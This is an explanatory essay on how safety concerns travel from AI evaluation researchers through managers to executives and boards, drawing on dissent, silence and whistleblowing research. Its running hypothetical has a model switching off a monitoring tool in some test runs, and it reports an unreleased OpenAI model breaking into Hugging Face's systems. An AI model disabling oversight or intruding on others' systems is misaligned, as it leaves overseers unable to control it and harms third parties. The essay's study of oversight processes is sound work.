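# How safety concerns travel upward inside AI labs when leaders relay but do not endorse them

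## What it means to pass on a concern without backing it

The researchers who test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour at the companies that build them rarely decide whether to release those systems. Their objections usually reach senior leaders through managers. A manager relays an objection without endorsing it by passing it to a superior while taking no position on whether it is right. This is common in large organisations of every kind, but it matters more when the objection concerns a product that could do serious harm.

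Suppose a researcher is testing a model her company plans to release on Thursday. In 6 of 200 trial runs, the model switched off a monitoring tool it had been instructed to leave on. She writes to her manager that six cases are too few to show how often customers would see this, and asks the company to postpone the release for two weeks so she can run a larger test. The manager forwards her message to the executive in charge of the release, who reads it between two meetings. The manager's only addition is the line "Passing this along."

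The executive has the researcher's full message but cannot tell whether the manager looked at the six runs, agrees about the delay, or thinks the researcher is overreacting. He could ask the manager, but the message doesn't require him to, and the request comes from someone two levels down whom he may never have met.

### What a manager can do with an objection

The manager could instead have blocked the objection by keeping it to himself, or softened it by replacing the researcher's message with a summary of his own ("a few open questions on monitoring, the team is on it") that left out the six runs and the two weeks. Both are forms of filtering, which means omitting, softening or reshaping information as it moves up a hierarchy. He could also have forwarded the message with support, adding "I checked the runs and I would hold the release." Or he could have redirected the researcher by telling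 her to take the objection to the security team herself. Redirection helps when the security team is the right audience, but it is also a polite way to get rid of a problem, because the researcher has to start again and the manager's name is no longer attached to the objection.

Endorsement is the manager's own stated support, either for the concern or for the action the researcher requests. A manager can easily support one without the other, and may believe the six runs are real but still think a two-week delay is excessive. Telling the executive this would be more useful than saying nothing. Open disagreement would also be more useful than silence, since the executive could then compare the manager's reasons with the researcher's.

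A manager can have fair reasons to forward a concern without comment. The manager may lack the expertise to judge it. Someone who runs a team of twenty may know little about the statistics of rare failures, and endorsing a concern without understanding it would mislead the executive. Staying neutral also helps both staff and executives trust the manager. Staff learn that their words will go up unaltered even when the manager privately disagrees, and executives learn that the manager's messages are not part of a campaign. Finally, the person or body with authority to act may have information that the manager lacks, such as another team's test results or a safeguard due to go live before the release, so a manager who gives a verdict too early could sway a decision that others are better placed to make.

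A manager may also pass on a warning without endorsing it to protect himself. If the model later causes harm, he can show that he sent the warning on, and if the warning proves mistaken or merely unwelcome, he can point out that he never backed it.

An executive who reads only "Passing this along" can't tell whether the manager who wrote it is being careful or self-protective. By adding "I can't judge the statistics, but the evaluation lead can," the manager explains the silence and identifies whom to ask, without taking a position on the concern. The case for neutrality is also strongest when managers treat every concern alike, because if they add a word of support to some messages, readers will assume they doubt the others.

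### The force of a concern

The force of a concern is how much of its evidence, urgency and request reaches the recipient, and how strongly it obliges the recipient to respond. Readers can check this in a real case by looking at five parts.

| Part | In the researcher's message | A version that has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model switched off the monitoring tool in 6 of 200 runs | "Some odd behaviour in testing" |
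| Stated uncertainty | Six cases are too few to estimate a rate | "It's probably nothing", or "The model disables monitoring" |
| Urgency | The release is on Thursday | "Worth a look this quarter" |
| Action requested | Postpone for two weeks and run a larger test | "For your awareness" |
| Who stands behind it | One named researcher | "Some people on the team feel" |

A summary can overstate a researcher's certainty as well as understate it. If it leaves out her doubts, the first person to check the numbers will trust her less. A concern can also reach the executive with its full force and all five parts intact but still be mistaken, in which case the executive can reject it for a good reason.

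When a manager forwards a concern without comment, the first four parts are preserved, but the fifth remains with one person. A reader who notices the manager's silence may discount the other four as well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how strongly a warning can bind the people who receive it. When an automated monitor detects that a model in training has likely breached a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The researcher's email has no such deadline, and if the executive does nothing, the release goes ahead on Thursday.

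### Upward, lateral and displaced dissent

The researcher chose to tell her manager rather than someone else. In *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale*, the communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing (1998) sorted disagreement at work by its audience. Upward dissent, which he called articulated, goes to supervisors and managers, who can act on it. Lateral dissent, which he called latent, goes to co-workers, typically when the routes upward seem hostile or useless. Displaced dissent goes to family or friends outside work, who cannot change the release date. People choose among these audiences partly out of fear of retaliation, meaning harm done to an employee for raising a concern.

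Whistleblowing to a regulator or the press is separate from all three. Like displaced dissent, it takes the matter outside the company, but a regulator can open an investigation and a newspaper can publish. Going around a supervisor to someone higher is called circumvention, and it is still upward dissent as long as the employee stays inside the organisation.

Of the routes a safety concern can take, the ordinary route up through management depends most on a manager's willingness to pass it on. A manager who endorses an objection, rather than just relaying someone else's, becomes a dissenter too and takes on whatever risk that brings. This helps explain why adding a sentence of support is harder than it looks.

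### From team lead to board

In a large AI company, a concern may pass through a team lead, the head of safety, an internal safety advisory group, the chief executive and a safety committee of the board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the upper part of this path in detail. The framework is the company's policy for models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

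An OpenAI spokesperson described the lower part of the reporting chain in an August 2026 statement to the news site TNW. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites the statement, which says that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The spokesperson was denying a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. That dispute is unresolved, but in both accounts senior specialists handle separate risks. TNW saw a case for either design. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed without anyone acting on them. Specialists inside the product teams are closer to the engineering, but they also work alongside the people who want to ship.

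The Safety Advisory Group sits above the head of safety and has an advisory role. Its members are internal leaders from across the company. Before a release, the group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and any observations that should affect how it interprets them. For models that may cross a danger threshold, it also receives a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, the remaining risk and any notable limitations in the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

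The six runs from the example could enter this process as one of the observations in the Capabilities Report, if whoever compiles it includes them. By then the researcher's objection would be a line in a document that other people wrote, and her request for a delay might be missing. OpenAI's instructions also steer the group towards modest requests, since the company wants recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating risks of severe harm.

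At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the advisory group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles the group's position when it needs a final decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and to publish its own reasons for deploying a major model. Its decision rules do not require the chief executive to reply to the group.

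OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of its board, in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) gave the committee oversight of major model releases. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

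The framework's first version, from 2023, gave directors more direct access to reports. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from that version in which the advisory group reviews all reports and sends them to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 decision rules, the group sends its recommendations to leadership, while the committee has "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. This difference matters when a concern is contested, because a director who has not heard of a dispute has little reason to request reports about it.

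OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 made board oversight more independent and more powerful. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It sits alongside a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had one year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Campaigners who had fought the restructuring saw the result as a real check. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*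 (2025), the Foundation now has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model.

These roles may change. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to the 2025 decision rules. In August 2026, however, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI slowed its work on new models in response. TNW pointed out that the company had not said who made that decision, so even with the roles written down, outsiders could not tell whether the advisers had asked for the slowdown or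 the chief executive had ordered it unprompted.

Written rules at other companies are often less clear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. The scores cover only written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse. But an employee relying only on the document may convince a manager, or even a head of safety, without knowing whether that person can stop a release or only pass the concern along.

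## Whom employees tell, and why they hold back

Managers can relay only the concerns they hear, and many employees don't raise theirs. Researchers have studied why for decades, mostly through surveys and interviews in workplaces such as banks, accounting firms and factories, but few of the people they questioned worked on AI. Since 2024, an open letter, interviews with insiders and collections of cases have given some idea of how staff at AI companies decide whether to speak up.

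### Which disagreements reach a supervisor

In Kassing's view, employees choose whom to tell by judging whether they will be seen as constructive critics or adversaries, and how likely retaliation is. Respondents to Kassing's 1998 scale rate their own habits, so it measures how readily people say they dissent, which may differ from what they do.

The scale also works poorly across countries. Croucher, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural measurement validation*, gave 1,657 employees in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States a shortened version with nine items on upward dissent and nine on lateral dissent. If nine items measure the same thing, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7 on a common index of this consistency. The lateral items reached 0.76, but the upward items reached only 0.48. Croucher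 and colleagues suspect that people in different countries attach different meanings to the same behaviour, and that the wording, which is more than twenty years old, may be outdated. Survey scores for upward dissent, the kind that matters most for a safety concern, should therefore be interpreted with caution.

Kassing and Armstrong (2002), in *Someone's going to hear about this*, examined whether the audience employees choose depends on what they disagree about. Employees reported how often they had voiced dissent to each audience about nine types of triggering event, including organisational change, inefficiency, resources, ethics and preventing harm. They were more likely to tell supervisors and co-workers about problems with colleagues, decisions and organisational change than about ethics or preventing harm to employees. How much they told family and friends did not vary with the subject.

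An objection to releasing an unsafe model only loosely resembles the concerns about ethics and harm that people raised less readily. The harm was to staff rather than to the public, and employees may have complained more about bad decisions simply because those are probably more common than ethical breaches. The researcher who wants to postpone Thursday's release can also present her objection as a disagreement about the date, which makes it an ordinary dispute over a decision.

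Other survey research has asked full-time employees what they considered before they dissented. The general workplace climate and their attachment to the workplace mattered more than fear of seeming adversarial or of retaliation. All of these considerations mattered more when employees dissented to a supervisor than to a co-worker. Managers and non-managers weighed them in much the same way, which suggests that a manager deciding whether to endorse someone else's concern weighs similar considerations to the person who raised it. These answers came from people who had spoken up, so they don't show how many others stayed silent out of fear.

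Employees often talk to co-workers before going to a boss. Kamrath's (2015) thesis, *The Co-Construction of Moral Emotions and Employee Treatment in the Workplace*, analysed the accounts of 123 full-time employees who felt that someone at work had been mistreated. These employees talked to colleagues to check whether their reaction was reasonable and to judge how risky it would be to say more, though some conversations turned into shared brooding. They went to management when they wanted something to change. A concern may therefore never reach a manager who could relay it if a colleague shrugs it off or warns the speaker against raising it.

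### When a supervisor does nothing

According to the Institute for PR's *Upward Dissent*, which summarises a 2009 study by Kassing, he surveyed 190 employees of various organisations in Arizona who had disagreed with a supervisor about the same issue at least three times. At first they mostly relied on facts and proposed solutions. When the supervisor failed to deal with the matter properly and promptly, they went around the supervisor or threatened to resign, and they did so sooner if the supervisor had reacted badly. Employees might keep going when a supervisor stalled, but tended to cut back when the response was unfavourable. The supervisor's reaction had no significant relationship with the number of times they raised the issue or the time between attempts.

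An executive may first hear of a concern when an angry employee threatens to resign. The employee may already have calmly presented the evidence to a supervisor who did nothing with it, without the executive knowing. Stalling is especially harmful when a release date is close, because a manager who replies "we're looking into it" may keep the researcher waiting politely until after the release.

Inaction is also the most common reason employees go over a supervisor's head. In another 2009 paper, summarised in strategy+business' *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command*, Kassing analysed questionnaires from about 150 employees in a large American city. The biggest group had raised a concern with a supervisor who showed no interest, or who promised to act and didn't. Others went higher because the supervisor managed work badly, and a third group because of misconduct such as harassment. These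 employees knew they were breaking the chain of command, and some felt they had to justify it by stressing the unethical side of the complaint or magnifying its severity.

That last finding makes circumvention less appealing. Going around the supervisor keeps the supervisor from filtering a concern, but it gives the employee a reason to overstate the case.

Kassing also collected about 140 people's accounts of going around or above a supervisor, and concluded that the tactic is risky but sometimes appropriate (ASU News, *Challenging workplace situations provide fodder for communication research*). Thom de Vries, a management researcher at the University of Groningen, reviewed this line of work and found that circumvention usually damaged the relationship with the supervisor. *Going around your boss* (de Vries, 2018) cites Kassing's 2007 findings that some supervisors were merely irritated,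 while others retaliated and made the employee's working life a "nightmare". Supervisors reacted worst when employees were pursuing their own interests. Some welcomed circumvention when the problem was urgent and affected the whole organisation, because the warning then reached senior managers quickly and undistorted.

It is not unusual for employees to communicate with people above their immediate supervisor. Older research that de Vries cites found that such contact made up 14 to 66 percent of workplace communication. He advises employees to keep their supervisor informed even when they go higher. A safety researcher could, for example, copy their manager on a message to the head of safety, so that the manager can add a view.

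### What employees keep to themselves

Everyone in Kassing's studies of repetition and circumvention had spoken up. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about times they had stayed silent. They recruited them from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The interviewees worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for an average of four years.

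Thirty-four of the 40 had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they considered important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not comfortable at all. The rest could speak only to some people or about some subjects. Most of that group could discuss a particular task or project but not a wider problem with the organisation.

Interviewees most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked, including ideas for improving it, followed at 35%, then disagreement with company policies or decisions at 22.5% and ethics or fairness at 20%. A safety objection can involve all four. A researcher who asks for a larger test is questioning a process and a decision, and may be implying that whoever designed the first test did it badly. One interviewee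 at a nonprofit described a similar situation, in which staff who noticed holes in the research process generally did not tell the project directors.

Problems with coworkers appear near the top of both lists, since Kassing and Armstrong found that people voiced them relatively often and Milliken and colleagues found that people often suppressed them. These results are compatible because working with others produces many complaints, and employees can raise many of them while keeping quiet about many others. Neither team could count how often problems arose, and without that total nobody can say what share of ethical concerns, or of any other kind, goes unspoken.

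The interviewees also explained their silence. Most gave more than one reason, so the shares overlap.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 interviewees | What they expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A negative label | 30% | Others would see them as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer |
| A damaged relationship | 27.5% | They would lose trust, acceptance or support |
| Futility | 25% | Nothing would change, or the listener would not respond |
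| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | They would lose their job or a promotion |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | A colleague or boss would be upset, embarrassed or in trouble |

About a third also pointed to their own inexperience or junior position, 30% to a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation, and 20% to a distant or unsupportive supervisor.

Milliken and colleagues traced how a label such as "troublemaker" could do lasting harm. Coworkers begin to read the person's ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. They trust the person less, leave him or her out of discussions and stop cooperating, so the person's work suffers and promotion becomes less likely. Milliken and colleagues called this part of their account speculative, and it describes what employees expected rather than what the interviewers saw happen. It does explain why a ban on retaliation may reassure people less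 than a company hopes. A company can forbid managers to dismiss anyone for raising a concern, but it is much harder to stop coworkers from inviting that person to fewer meetings, which can happen without anyone deciding to punish the person.

Twenty-six of the 34 people who had held back believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt uneasy raising it. Some had learned caution from their own experience, and others from seeing what happened to people who spoke up. A message sent up the hierarchy under one person's name may therefore reflect a worry that a whole team shares. The researcher's manager is better placed than the executive to find this out. Even if he took no position of his own, he could strengthen her message by adding that "three others on the team have seen the same thing."

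The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviewees described past events from memory. Milliken and colleagues thought that any wish to look good would have led interviewees to under-report staying silent, since MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up.

### Fear and futility

Fear and a sense of futility both keep employees silent, but they call for different remedies. A frightened employee needs protection, while one who thinks speaking up is pointless needs evidence that someone will act. In the 2003 interviews, ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation in the narrow sense of losing a job or promotion. Fear was more common only if it also includes concerns about being labeled or damaging relationships.

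*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found that whether speaking up seems safe and worthwhile depends on which leader the employee has in mind. The study drew on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing units and two research and development units chosen because they differed sharply on the "speak up" questions in a company survey. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

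Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the research, reports that when employees complained about immediate supervisors, they expressed futility more often than fear, by roughly 1.8 to 1, because they thought the supervisor could not act. Fear was more common in complaints about more senior leaders, and employees who described futility thought these leaders would not act because they were not interested. Much of the fear was closer to an automatic deference to authority than a response to anything a leader had done, so a friendly executive could not easily dispel it.

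If an employee already suspects that her manager has little power, he gives her no reason to think otherwise when he forwards her concern with only the note "Passing this along." Forwarding her message unaltered also puts her name in front of the people she fears most. A summary under his own name would protect her better but might weaken the evidence. If he forwards the original and adds his support, he preserves the evidence and takes on some of the exposure himself.

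Psych Safety's summary of the interviews also reports that formal routes such as hotlines, open-door policies and ombudspersons can make employees feel less safe, because a company that needs them seems to admit that speaking up is dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" Milliken and colleagues, by contrast, proposed an ombudsman as one way to raise problems outside the hierarchy. Both views may be right about different employees. The evidence for the first comes from interviews at a single company, which can show that some people think this way but not that a hotline reduces the number of concerns a company hears.

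Which leaders mattered most also varied with the work. In manufacturing it was the plant director, and in research and development it was the division head. In each case, employees were guided by whoever could settle the unit's main uncertainties. If AI companies resemble the research units, a considerate team lead may do little to encourage staff who think the executives in charge of releases do not want to hear objections.

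Low rank can make employees both afraid to speak up and doubtful that it would help, because they have less protection if it goes badly and less influence over decisions. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, by Elizabeth Morrison (one of the 2003 interviewers), Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. They found that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. The experiment is useful because the field otherwise relies heavily on what people remember and choose to report.

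### What staff at AI companies have said

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

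OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and valued rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The signers had asked for a "verifiably anonymous process", not just a hotline, for taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, as AIWI's 2025 *Call on AI Companies* notes. Such a process would let employees reach directors without relying on a manager to relay or endorse their concerns.

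Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the letter's signers, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already backed away from the policy of threatening departing employees' equity by the time the letter appeared. Unlike the fears that Milliken and colleagues recorded, this financial pressure was written into a contract and had a dollar value. It also applied to people who were leaving and no longer had to worry about a manager's opinion.

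One current employee who spoke to AIWI expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know the company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. AIWI reported that many of the people it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system, and that AI employees suspected a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. Here too, employees both feared speaking up and doubted it would help. They mostly feared losing standing, much as the MBA students did in 2003.

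These remarks are suggestive, but they aren't a measurement. AIWI quoted individuals without saying how many people it had interviewed, in a campaign post urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. People willing to talk to such a group may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The remarks also predate OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, which may have changed how insiders rate the risk of losing their jobs.

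A survey could fill part of this gap. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies. AIWI included questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors without collecting names. It promised a report, but in June 2026 it was still inviting responses and had not published any results. Even a large response would come from volunteers, so the results would be better evidence of the kinds of obstacles people face than of how common they are.

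Efforts to collect such evidence have met resistance. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### What happens to people who take a concern outside

The figures on retaliation come mostly from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They reconstructed each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, from the figure if none of the unclear cases fit to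 the figure if all of them did.

Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers (17 to 20 people). Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal at 20–30%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, helped those of 17–30%, and had little or no effect on the rest. About four-fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, so retaliation was not limited to junior staff.

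Beri and Baker also looked for what might have deterred these people. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%, and social costs in 47–77%. The ranges overlap too much to rank these deterrents, but they show that doubt that anyone would act is a serious obstacle even among people determined enough to become well-known whistleblowers.

Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. Kassing found a similar escalation among employees who repeated their concerns to an unresponsive supervisor, though they went next to a more senior manager rather than to a regulator or a newspaper. AIWI cites similar data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for useful reports of financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people it rewarded had first tried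 to resolve the matter internally.

Beri and Baker's sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, and retaliation may have helped make them famous, so the 57–67% figure should not be read as the odds that a safety researcher will suffer for emailing her manager. Most of the people in the sample had exposed fraud, safety violations or other wrongdoing, which provokes an employer more than a request for a two-week delay. Lists of notable whistleblowers also omit employees who raised a problem quietly and got an answer, as well as those who said nothing.

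Selection affects the figures on anonymity even more. Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought to stay anonymous, and two of those four were later identified against their wishes. Beri and Baker think the low share partly reflects the choice of famous cases, and that severe stress may also have clouded some people's judgement. By contrast, 16 of the 22 cases that AIWI assembled from AI and large technology companies in 2026 involved anonymous disclosures to journalists, all of which surfaced between March 2025 and February 2026. In the other six, people had given their names. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side, so this collection cannot establish a rate either, but it does suggest that AI insiders who take concerns outside their companies now often try to hide who they are.

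Employees have some reason to doubt that they can discuss concerns privately. One of AIWI's cases concerns a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff email and internal Slack messages, and had used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press. Although such a tool is aimed at leaks, it may also make some employees more careful about using Slack to sound out colleagues about a worry before taking it to a manager.

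All six named people had tried internal channels first. Jack Poulson, a Google employee, resigned after spending about a month seeking clarification about a censored search engine the company was building for China. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases against the company and received about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, had her manager's approval for a piece of research, but executives blocked its publication. AIWI describes her as having been pushed out, while Google said at the time that she had resigned.

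## How a concern weakens as managers pass it on

When an employee overcomes her fear and tells a manager about a concern, the manager has to decide how much of the bad news to pass on to someone more powerful, and in what form. Researchers have studied this process since the 1950s, mostly in laboratories. Some of their work explains how a concern weakens on the way up, and some explains why decision-makers may dismiss one that reaches them intact.

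### Reluctance to carry bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when they did nothing to cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Their participants learned that a stranger in the same experiment should phone home about some news, which was either very good or very bad. When the news was bad, they were more likely to tell the stranger to phone home without mentioning the news.

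According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, including how the recipient had treated the messenger before and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. People are therefore reluctant to deliver bad news even without any threat, though fear of retaliation can add to that reluctance. A manager who tells an executive "you may want to catch up with the evaluation team" behaves much like Rosen and Tesser's participants, passing on a message but leaving out the bad news.

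People hold back bad news even when they only have to post a card. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders sent on more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the news was important. The pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. This is a problem for safety concerns, because important bad news most needs to get through.

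*It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people in which messengers had good or bad news for someone who had contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. Messengers were more reluctant to pass on bad news whichever channel the recipient had used, even email, where they didn't have to watch the recipient's face. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good.

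Rosen and Tesser's participants and the people who found the postcards had no duty to report anything, whereas a manager usually has one. That duty probably weakens the effect. It may also change the effect's form, so that the manager delivers the news but in gentler words.

### Telling superiors what they want to hear

The MUM effect would make a manager hesitate to tell anyone bad news, but managers have a further reason to hesitate with their own boss, who influences their pay and promotion. In 1974 Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts ran three laboratory experiments in which participants played members of an organisation and chose which information to send to a superior, a subordinate or a peer. Participants sent favourable information upward more readily than unfavourable information, and those who distrusted the superior held back more of the damaging information.

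Managers can filter a concern this way without lying. The manager in the opening example could truthfully report that the model left its monitoring tool on in 194 of 200 runs and behaved differently in "a handful". An executive who heard only this would have no reason to ask for the other version.

Asking for bad news, as executives are usually advised to do, does little if a manager doesn't trust the executive with the answer. The manager is likely to learn more from how the executive treated the last person who raised a problem.

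### Conclusions travel without their evidence

A concern can lose its evidence even when every manager who passes it on is brave and well meaning. James March and Herbert Simon described this process in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Someone examines the evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only the conclusion. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption, because the doubts stay with the person who drew the conclusion. The recipient can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust that person.

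An executive responsible for a release cannot read 200 transcripts for each of several dozen tests, so somebody has to summarise them for her. But whoever writes the first summary then has a good deal of power, and people higher up may later treat that summary as if it were the evidence.

In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured what is lost when people retell information, using online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to short recorded forecasts about house prices in an American city or a retailer's revenue, then recorded their own versions for others. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall and was either reliable or unreliable. In the unreliable forecasts, speakers hedged, cited poor sources or admitted they had no credentials. The people retelling the forecasts could win a $20 bonus, depending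 on how closely their version's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's.

Other participants then heard either an original or a retelling. Among those who heard originals, switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations. After one retelling, it moved them by 0.88, about a third less. Switching from an unreliable speaker to a reliable one moved beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations among those who heard originals but by only 0.12 after one retelling, a loss of about nine-tenths of the information about how far to trust the forecast.

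With retelling, reliable forecasts seemed weaker and unreliable ones seemed stronger, until listeners treated them almost alike. In a company, a carefully documented failure and a colleague's hunch could look equally solid by the time they reach the executive. Graeber and colleagues cite a real case of overstatement from a 2014 review by the research organisation RAND. As the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons moved up the chain of command, people treated its conclusions as increasingly definite, and several qualifiers dropped out of the executive summary. NASA managers also left engineers' doubts out of a summary during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003.

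People who were paid to relay the forecast faithfully left out its reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. They could recall how reliable the speaker was when asked afterwards, so they hadn't forgotten it. They also rated reliability as important as the forecast itself, and most expected it to be easier to convey. Even when they were paid equally for both kinds of information, they lost about 30% of the forecast and 70% of the information about its reliability. The gap disappeared when the recording screen displayed a reminder to mention both.

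That remedy takes little effort, and an executive can supply it by asking "how sure is she?" But in a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that requests for information almost never explicitly asked how reliable the answer was.

These were spoken summaries by strangers with no careers at stake. A manager who forwards the researcher's email unaltered avoids the loss at first, but it can still happen at the next meeting, when the manager or the executive describes the email from memory to someone who hasn't read it.

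### Three managers in a row, or three separate routes

Small losses add up when a concern has to pass through several people. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations where every reviewer must approve a project with organisations where one reviewer's approval is enough. The following illustration uses the same structure.

Suppose each manager independently passes on a well-founded concern with probability 0.6. A concern that must go through three managers in a row reaches the executive with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If the employee instead has three independent routes straight to the executive, such as her manager, a safety officer and a board member, and each has the same 0.6 chance of passing the concern on, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The concern then reaches the executive 93.6% of the time.

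The separate routes also let through more false alarms. Suppose each person passes on an unfounded concern with probability 0.2.

| | Three managers in a row | Three independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a well-founded concern arrives | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| Chance that an unfounded concern arrives | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Arrivals from 100 well-founded and 900 unfounded concerns | about 22 and 7 | about 94 and 439 |

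With the chain, the executive receives about 29 concerns, and three-quarters of them are well founded. With separate routes, she receives about 533, and fewer than one in five are well founded. She gains 72 well-founded concerns but also 432 more false alarms, or six for each well-founded concern gained. This is worthwhile if checking a false alarm takes an afternoon and missing a real concern means releasing a dangerous model, but not if the volume leads her to stop reading.

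The 93.6% figure also depends heavily on the three people deciding independently. If they all take their cue from the same source, such as a vice-president who has told everyone that the date is fixed, they will all pass the concern on or all drop it. The concern then arrives 60% of the time, so the second and third routes add nothing. If they follow that source half the time and decide independently the other half, the figure is 76.8%. The same dependence helps a chain, because a concern that satisfies the first manager is more likely to satisfy the others. In the halfway case, the chain's success rate rises to 40.8%. A company that adds a hotline should therefore check who answers it, because someone who reports to the executive in charge of the release may not provide an independent route.

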